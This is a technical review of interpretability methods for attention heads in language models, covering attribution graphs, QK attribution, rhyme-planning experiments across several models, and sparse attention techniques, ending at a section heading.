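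Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* when Haiku gave the opposite of "petit" in French. "Antonym" features at the end of the prompt seem to change where heads attend, and this turns "small" into "large". The researchers call the interaction "invisible to our current approach" and mark it with a dotted line on their diagram. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model produced a synonym instead and its "say large" features weakened, which is evidence for the interaction. However, the answer changed only once the synonym features were at about four times their natural strength, so the size of the effect in a normal run is less certain.

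### The case for freezing attention

Freezing attention keeps the number of interactions manageable. Attention scores depend on pairs of features, so with 235 active features per token, each head would have 235² = 55,225 feature pairs for every pair of positions, even before accounting for the softmax.

With attention frozen, each feature has at most one edge to each later feature, and one backward pass finds every edge into a given target. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a full graph takes seconds to compute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Freezing attention also lets researchers first work out what the heads moved, given where they attended, and then ask why they attended there, as Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021. Methods that attribute attention scores to pairs of features address the second question.

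An edge gives the exact linear effect of one feature on another, given the attention weights of that run. It doesn't show what would happen if the feature were missing, because the heads might then attend elsewhere. This matters little if a head copies a finished decision and attends to the same place on every prompt, but if heads select among stored candidates, the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed, are most of the mechanism.

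The graphs still predict a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions were fairly good for effects one layer later but much worse for effects many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

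### What error nodes and pruning hide

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the transcoder misses part of what an MLP computed, the graph can show that something at that position affected the answer, but not what it was or where it came from. In one extreme case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

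In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) measured how much the method leaves out when applied to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images from text. For target features on the image side of the model, other features accounted for 46 per cent of the input in the pruned graph, error nodes for 30 per cent and the raw inputs for 12 per cent. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. For target features on the text side, other features accounted for 84 per cent. Mazur and colleagues also merge each feature's nodes across positions to keep graphs small, and warn that this can hide contributions that cancel. Merging also makes it harder to tell which position a head read from, although their graphs record where each feature was active.

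Ameisen and colleagues use another acronym prompt to show how pruning lowers a graph's completeness score. This score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as unexplained.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 55 nodes is far easier to read than one with 236, but it leaves almost a third of those inputs unexplained. Weak parallel routes are the most likely to be missing from the smaller graph, and a decision that many features or heads carry together could travel mostly along such routes.

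The graphs also include only active features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when the model recognises the person or thing in a question. A decision that works by keeping them off would not appear in the graph unless the researcher already knew to add those features.

### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" backwards, they found an important group of features at the newline token, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, combining the rhyme with the sense of the line only when it reached the last word.

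Features on the final "it" of the first line activate features for rhymes such as "it" and "et", which activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features at the newline have positive edges to "say rabbit" features just before the last word of the second line. Those edges must pass through attention heads because they connect different positions. The graph therefore shows that attention carried information about "rabbit" across the line, but not which heads carried it, whether they worked alone or in a chain, or why they read from the newline. The remark about an "invisible" interaction applies to the French antonym example, not this one, where the information that attention moved does have edges.

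To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the planned words and rhyme sounds at the newline and injected others, which strongly changed the probabilities for the last word. In one version, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They repeated the intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, and it had an effect only at the newline. The newline is thus a planning site, a position where the model stores information about a future word for later use. The result also suggests that the relevant heads read from the newline.

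The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole second line. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The researchers may not have required the exact word, since they list "Soft and slow like a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit". If such lines count, the injected feature sometimes controls the meaning of the last word more than the exact word.

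The planned word also affects what comes before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

This is strong evidence of an early decision, but the decision may not be final at the newline, where the model represents at least two candidates. A head can't select "rabbit" over "habit" by changing where it attends, because both candidates are at the newline and the head's OV circuit acts on both. The choice could depend on the candidates' relative strengths, on different heads carrying different candidates, or on words the model writes later.

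It's also unclear how general the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, in which case the plan would be hidden in the error nodes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models similar to those in Haiku.

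### Planning in Qwen3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, applies the method to the open Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if a representation of a future word passes two tests. In the forward test, the representation must cause the model to output that word later, beyond the next token. In the backward test, it must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word. On the prompt "The capital of Texas", for example, a representation of "Austin" might lead the model to say "Austin" after "is". This would fail the backward test, because the model could predict "is" without knowing the capital.

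Both tests require interventions, since one can often decode a future word that the model hasn't planned. Hanna and Ameisen trained a probe to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer. They then replaced all activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model introduced that other animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

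In the simplest planning task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the choice of "an" depends on the next word. In another, the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number of animals left. The researchers measured how often the models chose the less common form, "an" or "is", when that form was correct.

| Parameters | "an" | "is" |
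|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | fails |
| 4 billion | sometimes | slightly below chance |
| 8 billion | more often than at 4 billion | always |
| 14 billion | over 80% | always |

The small models didn't fail because they couldn't subtract. They wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

In the graphs, features for "accountant" are active at "is" and activate other features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The planning features had little effect when the right article was "a", which the models are more likely to produce anyway.

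But this kind of planning doesn't need a routing head between the planned word and the article. The "accountant" features and the output "an" are both at the position of "is", so one can influence the other through the residual stream and the MLPs. Heads are needed earlier, to bring the description of the job to that position.

A related experiment on Chinese shows one way to detect steps hidden in error nodes. Chinese nouns need a measure word, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the graphs often had no features for specific measure words. The researchers swapped planning features between ten prompts and got the expected measure word in up to 52.2 per cent of cases. When they prevented later features and MLPs from responding, the effect was about half as large. Later MLPs therefore passed on part of the effect, even where the transcoders had no feature for it.

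Hanna and Ameisen tested rhyming with 985 opening lines. The largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if a matching vowel was enough. Its graphs differ from Haiku's. The end of the first line has features for the sound of the rhyme, such as "-ayed", but usually none for a particular word, and the model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active, and heads seem to attend back to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward. This is closer to retrieving a constraint late than to copying a finished decision.

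In the forward test, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, or up to 60 per cent counting vowel rhymes. In the backward test, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, and had the steered model complete each. If the earlier words in the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line, but the success rates for the two lines were about the same.

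The Qwen3 models therefore choose a rhyme sound ahead of time but rarely build the line towards it. There may be exceptions over short distances, since in a small minority of couplets a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". The comparison with Haiku is loose because the two studies used different models, transcoders and tests.

Hanna and Ameisen state that their edges are exact only for the given attention patterns and do not include the effect of features on those patterns. This caveat applies directly to their account of rhyme, in which the "near end of line" features act by changing where heads attend. The graph can't contain that step, so the researchers tested it separately:

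1. They strongly suppressed the "near end of line" features and found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most.
2. In a new run without that suppression, they moved those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token of the prompt.
3. They measured how often the second line still rhymed.

All the couplets in this test originally rhymed. Suppressing the features themselves had reduced the rhyming rate to below 20 per cent in all but the smallest model. Redirecting the five heads left the rate 20 to 30 points higher than that, but still far below 100 per cent. This is good evidence that attention to the first line helps the model rhyme. It is weaker evidence that those particular heads matter, because the researchers report no comparison with redirecting five other heads.

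## Methods that add attention heads to attribution graphs

Attribution graphs built from transcoders leave out which head carried a piece of information and why that head attended where it did. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method that recovers much of both. It explains a head's attention scores in terms of pairs of features, and it splits each edge of the graph among the heads that contribute to it.

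### Explaining an attention score

The method uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained dictionaries that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. Unlike a transcoder, an SAE reconstructs the same vector that it reads. With an SAE on the residual stream, the stream at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im}\,v_m + b + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $a_{im}$ is the activation of feature $m$, $v_m$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the SAE misses. Substituting this into the attention score for both the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ gives

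$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m\sum_n a_{im}\,a_{jn}\; v_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_n \;+\; (\text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon).$$

Each term in the double sum corresponds to one query feature and one key feature. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. The terms add up to the exact score, so sorting them by size shows which pairs made the head attend to $j$. If the model normalises the stream before the head, the researchers first apply that step to the feature vectors as a fixed linear map.

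The attention score also includes bias terms. The query-side bias paired with a key feature makes the head attend more to certain content, whatever the current token is. A query feature paired with the key-side bias has no such effect because, apart from normalisation, it adds the same amount to every position's score, and the softmax cancels it.

### Dividing an edge among heads

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so we also need to know which heads are worth explaining. Suppose a source feature $s$ at position $j$ affects a target feature $t$ at position $i$, one layer later. The contribution of head $h$ to that edge is its head loading:

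$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\,a_t\;\left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ij} .$$

The loadings of all heads in the layer add up to the part of the edge that attention carries. For example, an edge of 3.6 might consist of 3.3 from one head and 0.1 from each of three others.

This works only if the edge spans a single attention layer, because the number of possible chains of heads grows too quickly with more layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads in the same layer can still share an edge, but a chain of heads appears as a series of edges with readable features in between.

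The method's main weakness is its handling of MLPs. In a transcoder graph, the effect of one feature on another through an MLP is linear. Here the original MLP sits between the two SAEs, and Kamath and colleagues approximate its effect with a gradient, which is accurate only for small changes around the prompt being studied. A neuron that is switched off can have a gradient of zero even if a slightly stronger input would switch it on. They therefore warn that edges through MLPs may be uninterpretable or specific to one prompt. They also tried two kinds of trained attention features that would have let them keep the transcoders, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

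### Choosing the right letter in Chinchilla

Multiple-choice questions show what the method adds, because the answer depends on which letter the heads attend to. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had already studied such questions in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Giving the letter is a separate skill, and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 32 per cent when graded on the text of the answers but 26 per cent, close to chance, when it had to give a letter. The large version scored 68 per cent by letter.

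Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers used direct logit attribution to find 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. Patching in all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question.

The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option. That letter comes before its answer text, and a token can't attend to later positions, so the letter's token can't contain the information that its answer is correct. This information has to reach the heads mostly through their queries. The researchers found that head L24H18 moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. L24H18 has little direct effect on the logits but a large total effect.

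To see what the queries contain, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many questions and its deviation from that average:

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta_q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k .$$

Only the last term separated right from wrong options. The query seems to specify a particular option, such as "the second item", and each key identifies its own place in the list. If the query were instead a general one that matched any correct label, the average query $\bar q$ would be enough, and the third term would separate the options.

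The researchers compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. Three is a natural choice because four options can differ from their average in at most three independent directions. These dimensions only partly represent an option's position in the list, such as "second item". When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what the heads match must be specific to the usual letters.

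### "Correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, where option B (1945) is correct. They used head loadings to find the heads that select the letter, then used QK attribution to show that two interactions make these heads attend more to correct answers. The key-side "correct answer" feature interacts with the query-side bias, which is present on every prompt, and with query-side features for giving a multiple-choice answer.

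In a made-up version with three options, each option gets a score of 1 from other terms. The "correct answer" feature on B adds 1 through the query-side bias and 2 through the multiple-choice feature.

| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| No multiple-choice feature in the query | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| No "correct answer" feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
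| "Correct answer" feature on C instead of B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.05 |
| "Correct answer" feature on both B and C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 |

The researchers steered the "correct answer" features on the key side in three ways: weakening them on B, weakening them on B while adding them to A, and weakening them on B while adding them to C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism. The tests that add the features to A or C are the most informative because the proposed mechanism also predicts which wrong letter should replace B. Weakening the features on B alone might change the answer just by damaging the heads.

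This is close to the query that Lieberum and colleagues looked for in Chinchilla but did not find. The difference may come from which tokens the heads read. In Haiku, the steered tokens run from the text of one answer to the start of the next answer's text, so they come late enough to hold a judgement about the earlier answer. Chinchilla's heads read the answer's letter, which comes too early to hold that judgement. Both models select among stored candidates, but in Haiku the decision is in the key at the chosen option, while in Chinchilla other heads have already brought it to the last token, where it shapes the query.

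It's less clear how Haiku determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

Calling these "multiple-choice heads" would also be misleading. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) later examined one of them on a broad range of text, and none of the passages on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers, the head used different features but worked in a similar way. It matched a query for relevant content with content that the model had marked as relevant, then copied that content. The head's key weights also map several features that mark content as relevant close together, although these features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. The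 researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they don't yet have a description of it precise enough to test.

### Copying a repeated name

Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern by copying what followed it the first time. QK attribution shows that the heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads copy "Aunt" information onto "Sally". They attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because query features for first names match key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

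To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with the highest loadings between the two positions, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Since the name was still available to copy, this failure came from a change in where the heads attended.

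Not all of these heads may carry the name in a normal run. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many for the same effect. They attribute this to self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when the steered heads stop. Breaking a behaviour can therefore require steering many more heads than normally produce it, although the researchers have not yet studied this effect in detail.

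A single head can also use several independent matches. Suppose the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides match each other. Mixed pairs, such as the "Mary" query feature with the aunt-or-uncle key feature, contribute little to the attention score. If the head compared only one number from the query with one number from the key, strong contributions from both matched pairs would imply strong contributions from the mixed pairs too. The head must therefore use at least two dimensions.

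Some induction heads match sounds. Luger and colleagues found one that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and its key contains a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although the head uses rhyme to choose where to attend, its OV circuit copies only the line break, which helps the model predict that the line ends after "gleam".

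### When the choice of head is the decision

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the step they expected, in which the model works out "yellow" and compares it with the stated colour. Instead, features on "banana" strongly activated "plausible properties" features in the yellow prompt and "discordant statements" features in the red one. The "banana" features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the outcome.

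The heads differed, however. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The two groups' OV circuits turn similar "banana" content into opposite answers, so the answer depends on which group attends to it. A transcoder graph would show the edges to the two answers but not the change of heads that produced them.

The researchers tested this on the "yellow" prompt by weakening a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head was enough to reverse the answer. Both groups also responded differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23", so their role isn't limited to colours.

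In this case, the verdict arises as the heads move information, so they aren't carrying a finished decision. Before the heads act, the stated colour and the fruit are available at separate positions, but the researchers found no sign of a verdict.

### What feature pairs don't explain

Feature pairs explain a head's scores but not its attention weights, which also depend on the other positions. In the last row of the multiple-choice table, B's weight falls from 0.91 to 0.49 only because C now has the same score. For any two positions $j$ and $k$, the comparison is exact:

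$$\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik} .$$

One can therefore explain the ratio of two weights by subtracting one list of feature pairs from the other. In a long prompt, it is hard to know which positions to compare. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

A head that Luger and colleagues studied shows why these effects matter. They gave Haiku 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. This was mostly because the country's query matched the keys of its own cities poorly. After the researchers subtracted the averages, the query had a clearly negative similarity to those keys (−0.47 on a scale from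 −1 to 1) and almost no similarity to the keys of foreign cities (0.01). An explanation of the attended position alone would miss the negative similarity to the other cities.

Another gap is that the features don't include the positional information that rotary embeddings add. If a story mentions two aunts, the model may need that information to copy the more recent name. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in induction for later work.

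Attributions on individual prompts may also fail to predict what a head does on other prompts. Haiku's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

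### Training substitutes for attention layers

Several groups have tried to train a substitute for attention layers, similar to the transcoders that replace MLPs. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes attempts at Anthropic that preceded Kamath and colleagues' method. The team first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate a model's attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the layer was hard to optimise and the results remained messy.

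Multi-token transcoders were more successful. They compute features at the source position, move them with a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and write the result at the destination. Each feature therefore has a fixed list of heads that carry it. On an 18-layer model, restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This is moderate evidence that several heads jointly carry a single piece of information. If so, it may be better to search for a group of heads than for a single routing head.

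Multi-token transcoders take attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain why the heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues tried to address that by training matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce the patterns. However many features they added, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, which was still poor.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, instead learns new attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few are active at once, and each writes in a single direction. In automated tests, these heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, but many of Lorsa's parameters end up unused. The later *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced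 this waste and improved the reconstruction by starting the training in the directions that the original heads use.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, with attention features as nodes alongside the MLP features. However, a Lorsa head has its own QK circuit, so it could attend to a position for different reasons than the original heads do, even if its output is accurate. Testing whether people can interpret its features doesn't show whether it does.

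Luger and colleagues also point out that each feature in SAEs on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa writes in only one direction. A head that copies any name would therefore have to be represented by many separate features, although it may be simpler to understand as one mechanism.

### Making the model itself sparser

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model rather than the graph. They continue training an existing model with a gate on every attention edge, which is open with probability

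$$P(\text{open}_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}} .$$

A closed gate sets the edge to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original value. The remaining weights no longer have to add up to 1, so a head can write nothing when it has no useful information to copy.

In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of attention edges stayed active, and the loss was about 3.50, compared with 3.48 in the original model. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent stayed active, and the loss was about 2.29, compared with 2.25. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads explained 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original.

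The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2. They measured how much of an edge depends on a head by blocking every path through that head:

$$E_{s\to t}(h) = E_{s\to t} - E_{s\to t}^{\text{without } h} .$$

Unlike head loadings, these values don't have to add up to the edge's attribution, because a path through two heads counts towards both. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of an edge's attribution. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours.

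For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 80 per cent of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues say that this agrees with the account of antonyms in Haiku, though the agreement is loose. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "opposite" features in Haiku's queries, the model began to offer synonyms. In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features act mainly through the keys, while the queries depend on features for bracketed tokens.

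The results show that attention can be much sparser with almost no drop in prediction quality. But the graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original even if its loss is similar. In a toy example by the same researchers, models trained with and without the sparsity penalty both added two-digit numbers correctly but used very different attention patterns.

### Tracing heads without training anything

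Other methods work directly with a model's queries and keys. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified features that GPT-2's heads use to communicate in the task with Mary and John. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits for individual prompts through small subspaces of queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such subspaces and shows that some represent categories of meaning and others represent which items in a text belong together. Like the three dimensions in Chinchilla, these subspaces can show what a head matches without requiring a dictionary of features.

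*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces whole routes from a single run. Its algorithm, Unpack, gives each head and MLP credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit and passes this credit backwards. At a head, it divides the credit among the positions that the head read. It then splits each position's share equally between the query, key and value, and divides each third among the earlier components that supplied it. Unpack labels every step as query, key or value, so a route shows whether an earlier head affected where a later head read or what it copied.

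On the task with Mary and John, path patching had shown that the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers. Unpack ranked them first among the inputs to those queries and found them in every case. Among the inputs to the keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48 per cent of cases. Unpack also recovered two other connections from the earlier study, each through the expected input.

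The ranking left out the first layer of heads, which receive high credit on almost any prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the results with those from prompts in which no name repeats. The first layer's components appeared about as often as before, while the known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop was only about 15 points, and other components dropped by up to 19. The comparison therefore shows that the first layer's components appear whether or not a name repeats, but it doesn't clearly identify the heads that matter most for the names.

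In a separate test on five Pythia models, the researchers scored how strongly each component influences later attention or MLPs and compared the scores with the damage from cutting those connections. The rank correlations within layers averaged between 0.72 and 0.96. These results support the scores for ordinary text, but they don't validate the routes for particular prompts. The routes also can't show whether a head's query matters more than its value, because the method assigns each a third of the credit in advance. Chen and colleagues say that credit measures a component's contribution to the computation that took place, not what would happen if the component were missing.

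*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) describes the simplest method. It scores each attention edge by its weight times the length of the value vector at the position the edge reads from. Starting at the last token, the method keeps the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, then does the same for the positions those edges came from, for up to four steps. This takes one run of the model, while removing each of GPT-2 small's heads in turn takes 145 runs.

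They checked the edges by blocking them and comparing the damage with that from blocking ten random sets of edges, each the same size as the original set. They did this on 100 prompts for each combination of task and model.

| Task and model | Drop with chosen edges | Drop with random edges | Prompts where chosen edges did no more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
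| Names, GPT-2 medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Induction, GPT-2 small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction, GPT-2 medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |

The drops are in the logit difference between names for the first task and in the correct token's logit for induction. The chosen edges matter more than most, but the score ignores the direction in which a head writes, so an edge can rank highly even if it carries nothing relevant to the answer. The method also doesn't explain why any head attended where it did.

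The random control is also weak. Most edges have very small attention weights, so blocking a random set removes much less attention than blocking the strongest edges. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gap and that they haven't measured how much. A fairer control would block random edges with the same total attention as the strongest ones.

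## Patching the heads that carry a planned rhyme

Attribution graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku holds candidate rhymes at the line break of a couplet, but they don't show which heads put them there or which heads read them later. Two studies from 2026 looked for such heads by patching open models. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, traces how a rhyme reaches the line break. *What's the plan?*, by Maar and colleagues, traces how it gets from there to the words of the second line. Each study found a small group of heads, but in different models.

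### Two routes to the second rhyme

A typical prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a newline token. The model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night". To do so, it needs the sound of the rhyme word, "fright", at the position just before "night". Attention can bring it there in two ways:

- A head in the second line attends to "fright" and copies its sound.
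- A head at the newline copies the sound from "fright", and a head in a higher layer then copies it from the newline to the second line.

The route through the newline needs two sets of heads. The heads that write to the newline must be in lower layers than the heads that read from it, because a head can read only what lower layers have written. The newline is a planning site only if the model uses this route. A model can use both routes at once, so blocking one may change very little.

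### Probing and patching disagree about the newline

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the residual stream at a single position. That word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better on ordinary text than guessing from word frequencies, but they did much better on couplets.

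In Gemma-3, the probe at the newline also beat the probe at the next token, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. The newline probe had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models too, but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. The probe results alone would suggest that the largest model in every family plans at the newline.

To test this, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words:

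- doom and dread
- bliss and joy
- dark and night
- grief and pain
- fright and fear

The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a change in the ending probably comes from the sound rather than the topic. Both prompts in a pair also start the second line with the same words, such as "and hoped that". The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with an activation from the "fear" prompt and let the model finish the line. They did this 20 times for each pair and measured the share of lines that took the other prompt's rhyme, which they call the corrupt rhyme rate. One success was "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

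The table shows this rate for four of the models when the researchers replaced a token's activations at every layer.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

No other model exceeded 7 per cent at the newline, and rates that low may reflect chance rhymes. The newline contains the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing it there doesn't change the line's ending. Heads at the newline may collect the rhyme only because they attend to nearby words.

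Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found a similar mismatch in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The prompts were pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and the model had to write the fourth. When Jacopin replaced the newline's entire residual stream at every layer with the other poem's, the model wrote the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 per cent.

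The patch did affect the text, though. The new line opened with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 times normally. The newline therefore carried some information about that word, which the model used for the next token but not for the rhyme several words later. Jacopin has also added a correction to the earlier paper on routing heads, which now places the effective site in these small models at the last token of the prompt instead of the newline.

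### The shift near layer 30

Replacing activations one layer at a time shows at which layer the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, patching the rhyme word has a strong effect, while patching the newline has none. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the rhyme word drops sharply and the effect at the newline rises. The newline effect peaks at 63 per cent in layer 33, with a 95 per cent interval from 48 to 78. Individual pairs of prompts range from 40 to 90 per cent at that layer.

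We would expect this crossover if heads near layer 30 copy the rhyme. If we replace "fright" with "fear" at layer 10, the heads that later copy from this position will copy the sound of "fear". By layer 35, they have already copied "fright", so the replacement comes too late. At the newline, a patch at layer 10 comes too early, because the heads will still add the sound of "fright" afterwards. A patch at layer 33 replaces a stream that already contains that sound.

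Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have no such crossover. Patching the rhyme word works across their layers, but patching the newline doesn't work at any layer. These models seem to attend directly to the rhyme word while they generate the second line.

To check whether any disturbance at the rhyme word would produce the new rhyme, Ma and Rui also tried a vector of zeros and an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both produced it at rates near zero. Patching the comma between the rhyme word and the newline had almost no effect in Gemma-3-27B either. They also tried steering instead of patching, adding the average difference between two rhymes to the residual stream. Steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 gave the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time. The other two large models again responded only at the rhyme word.

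### Five heads that bring the rhyme to the newline

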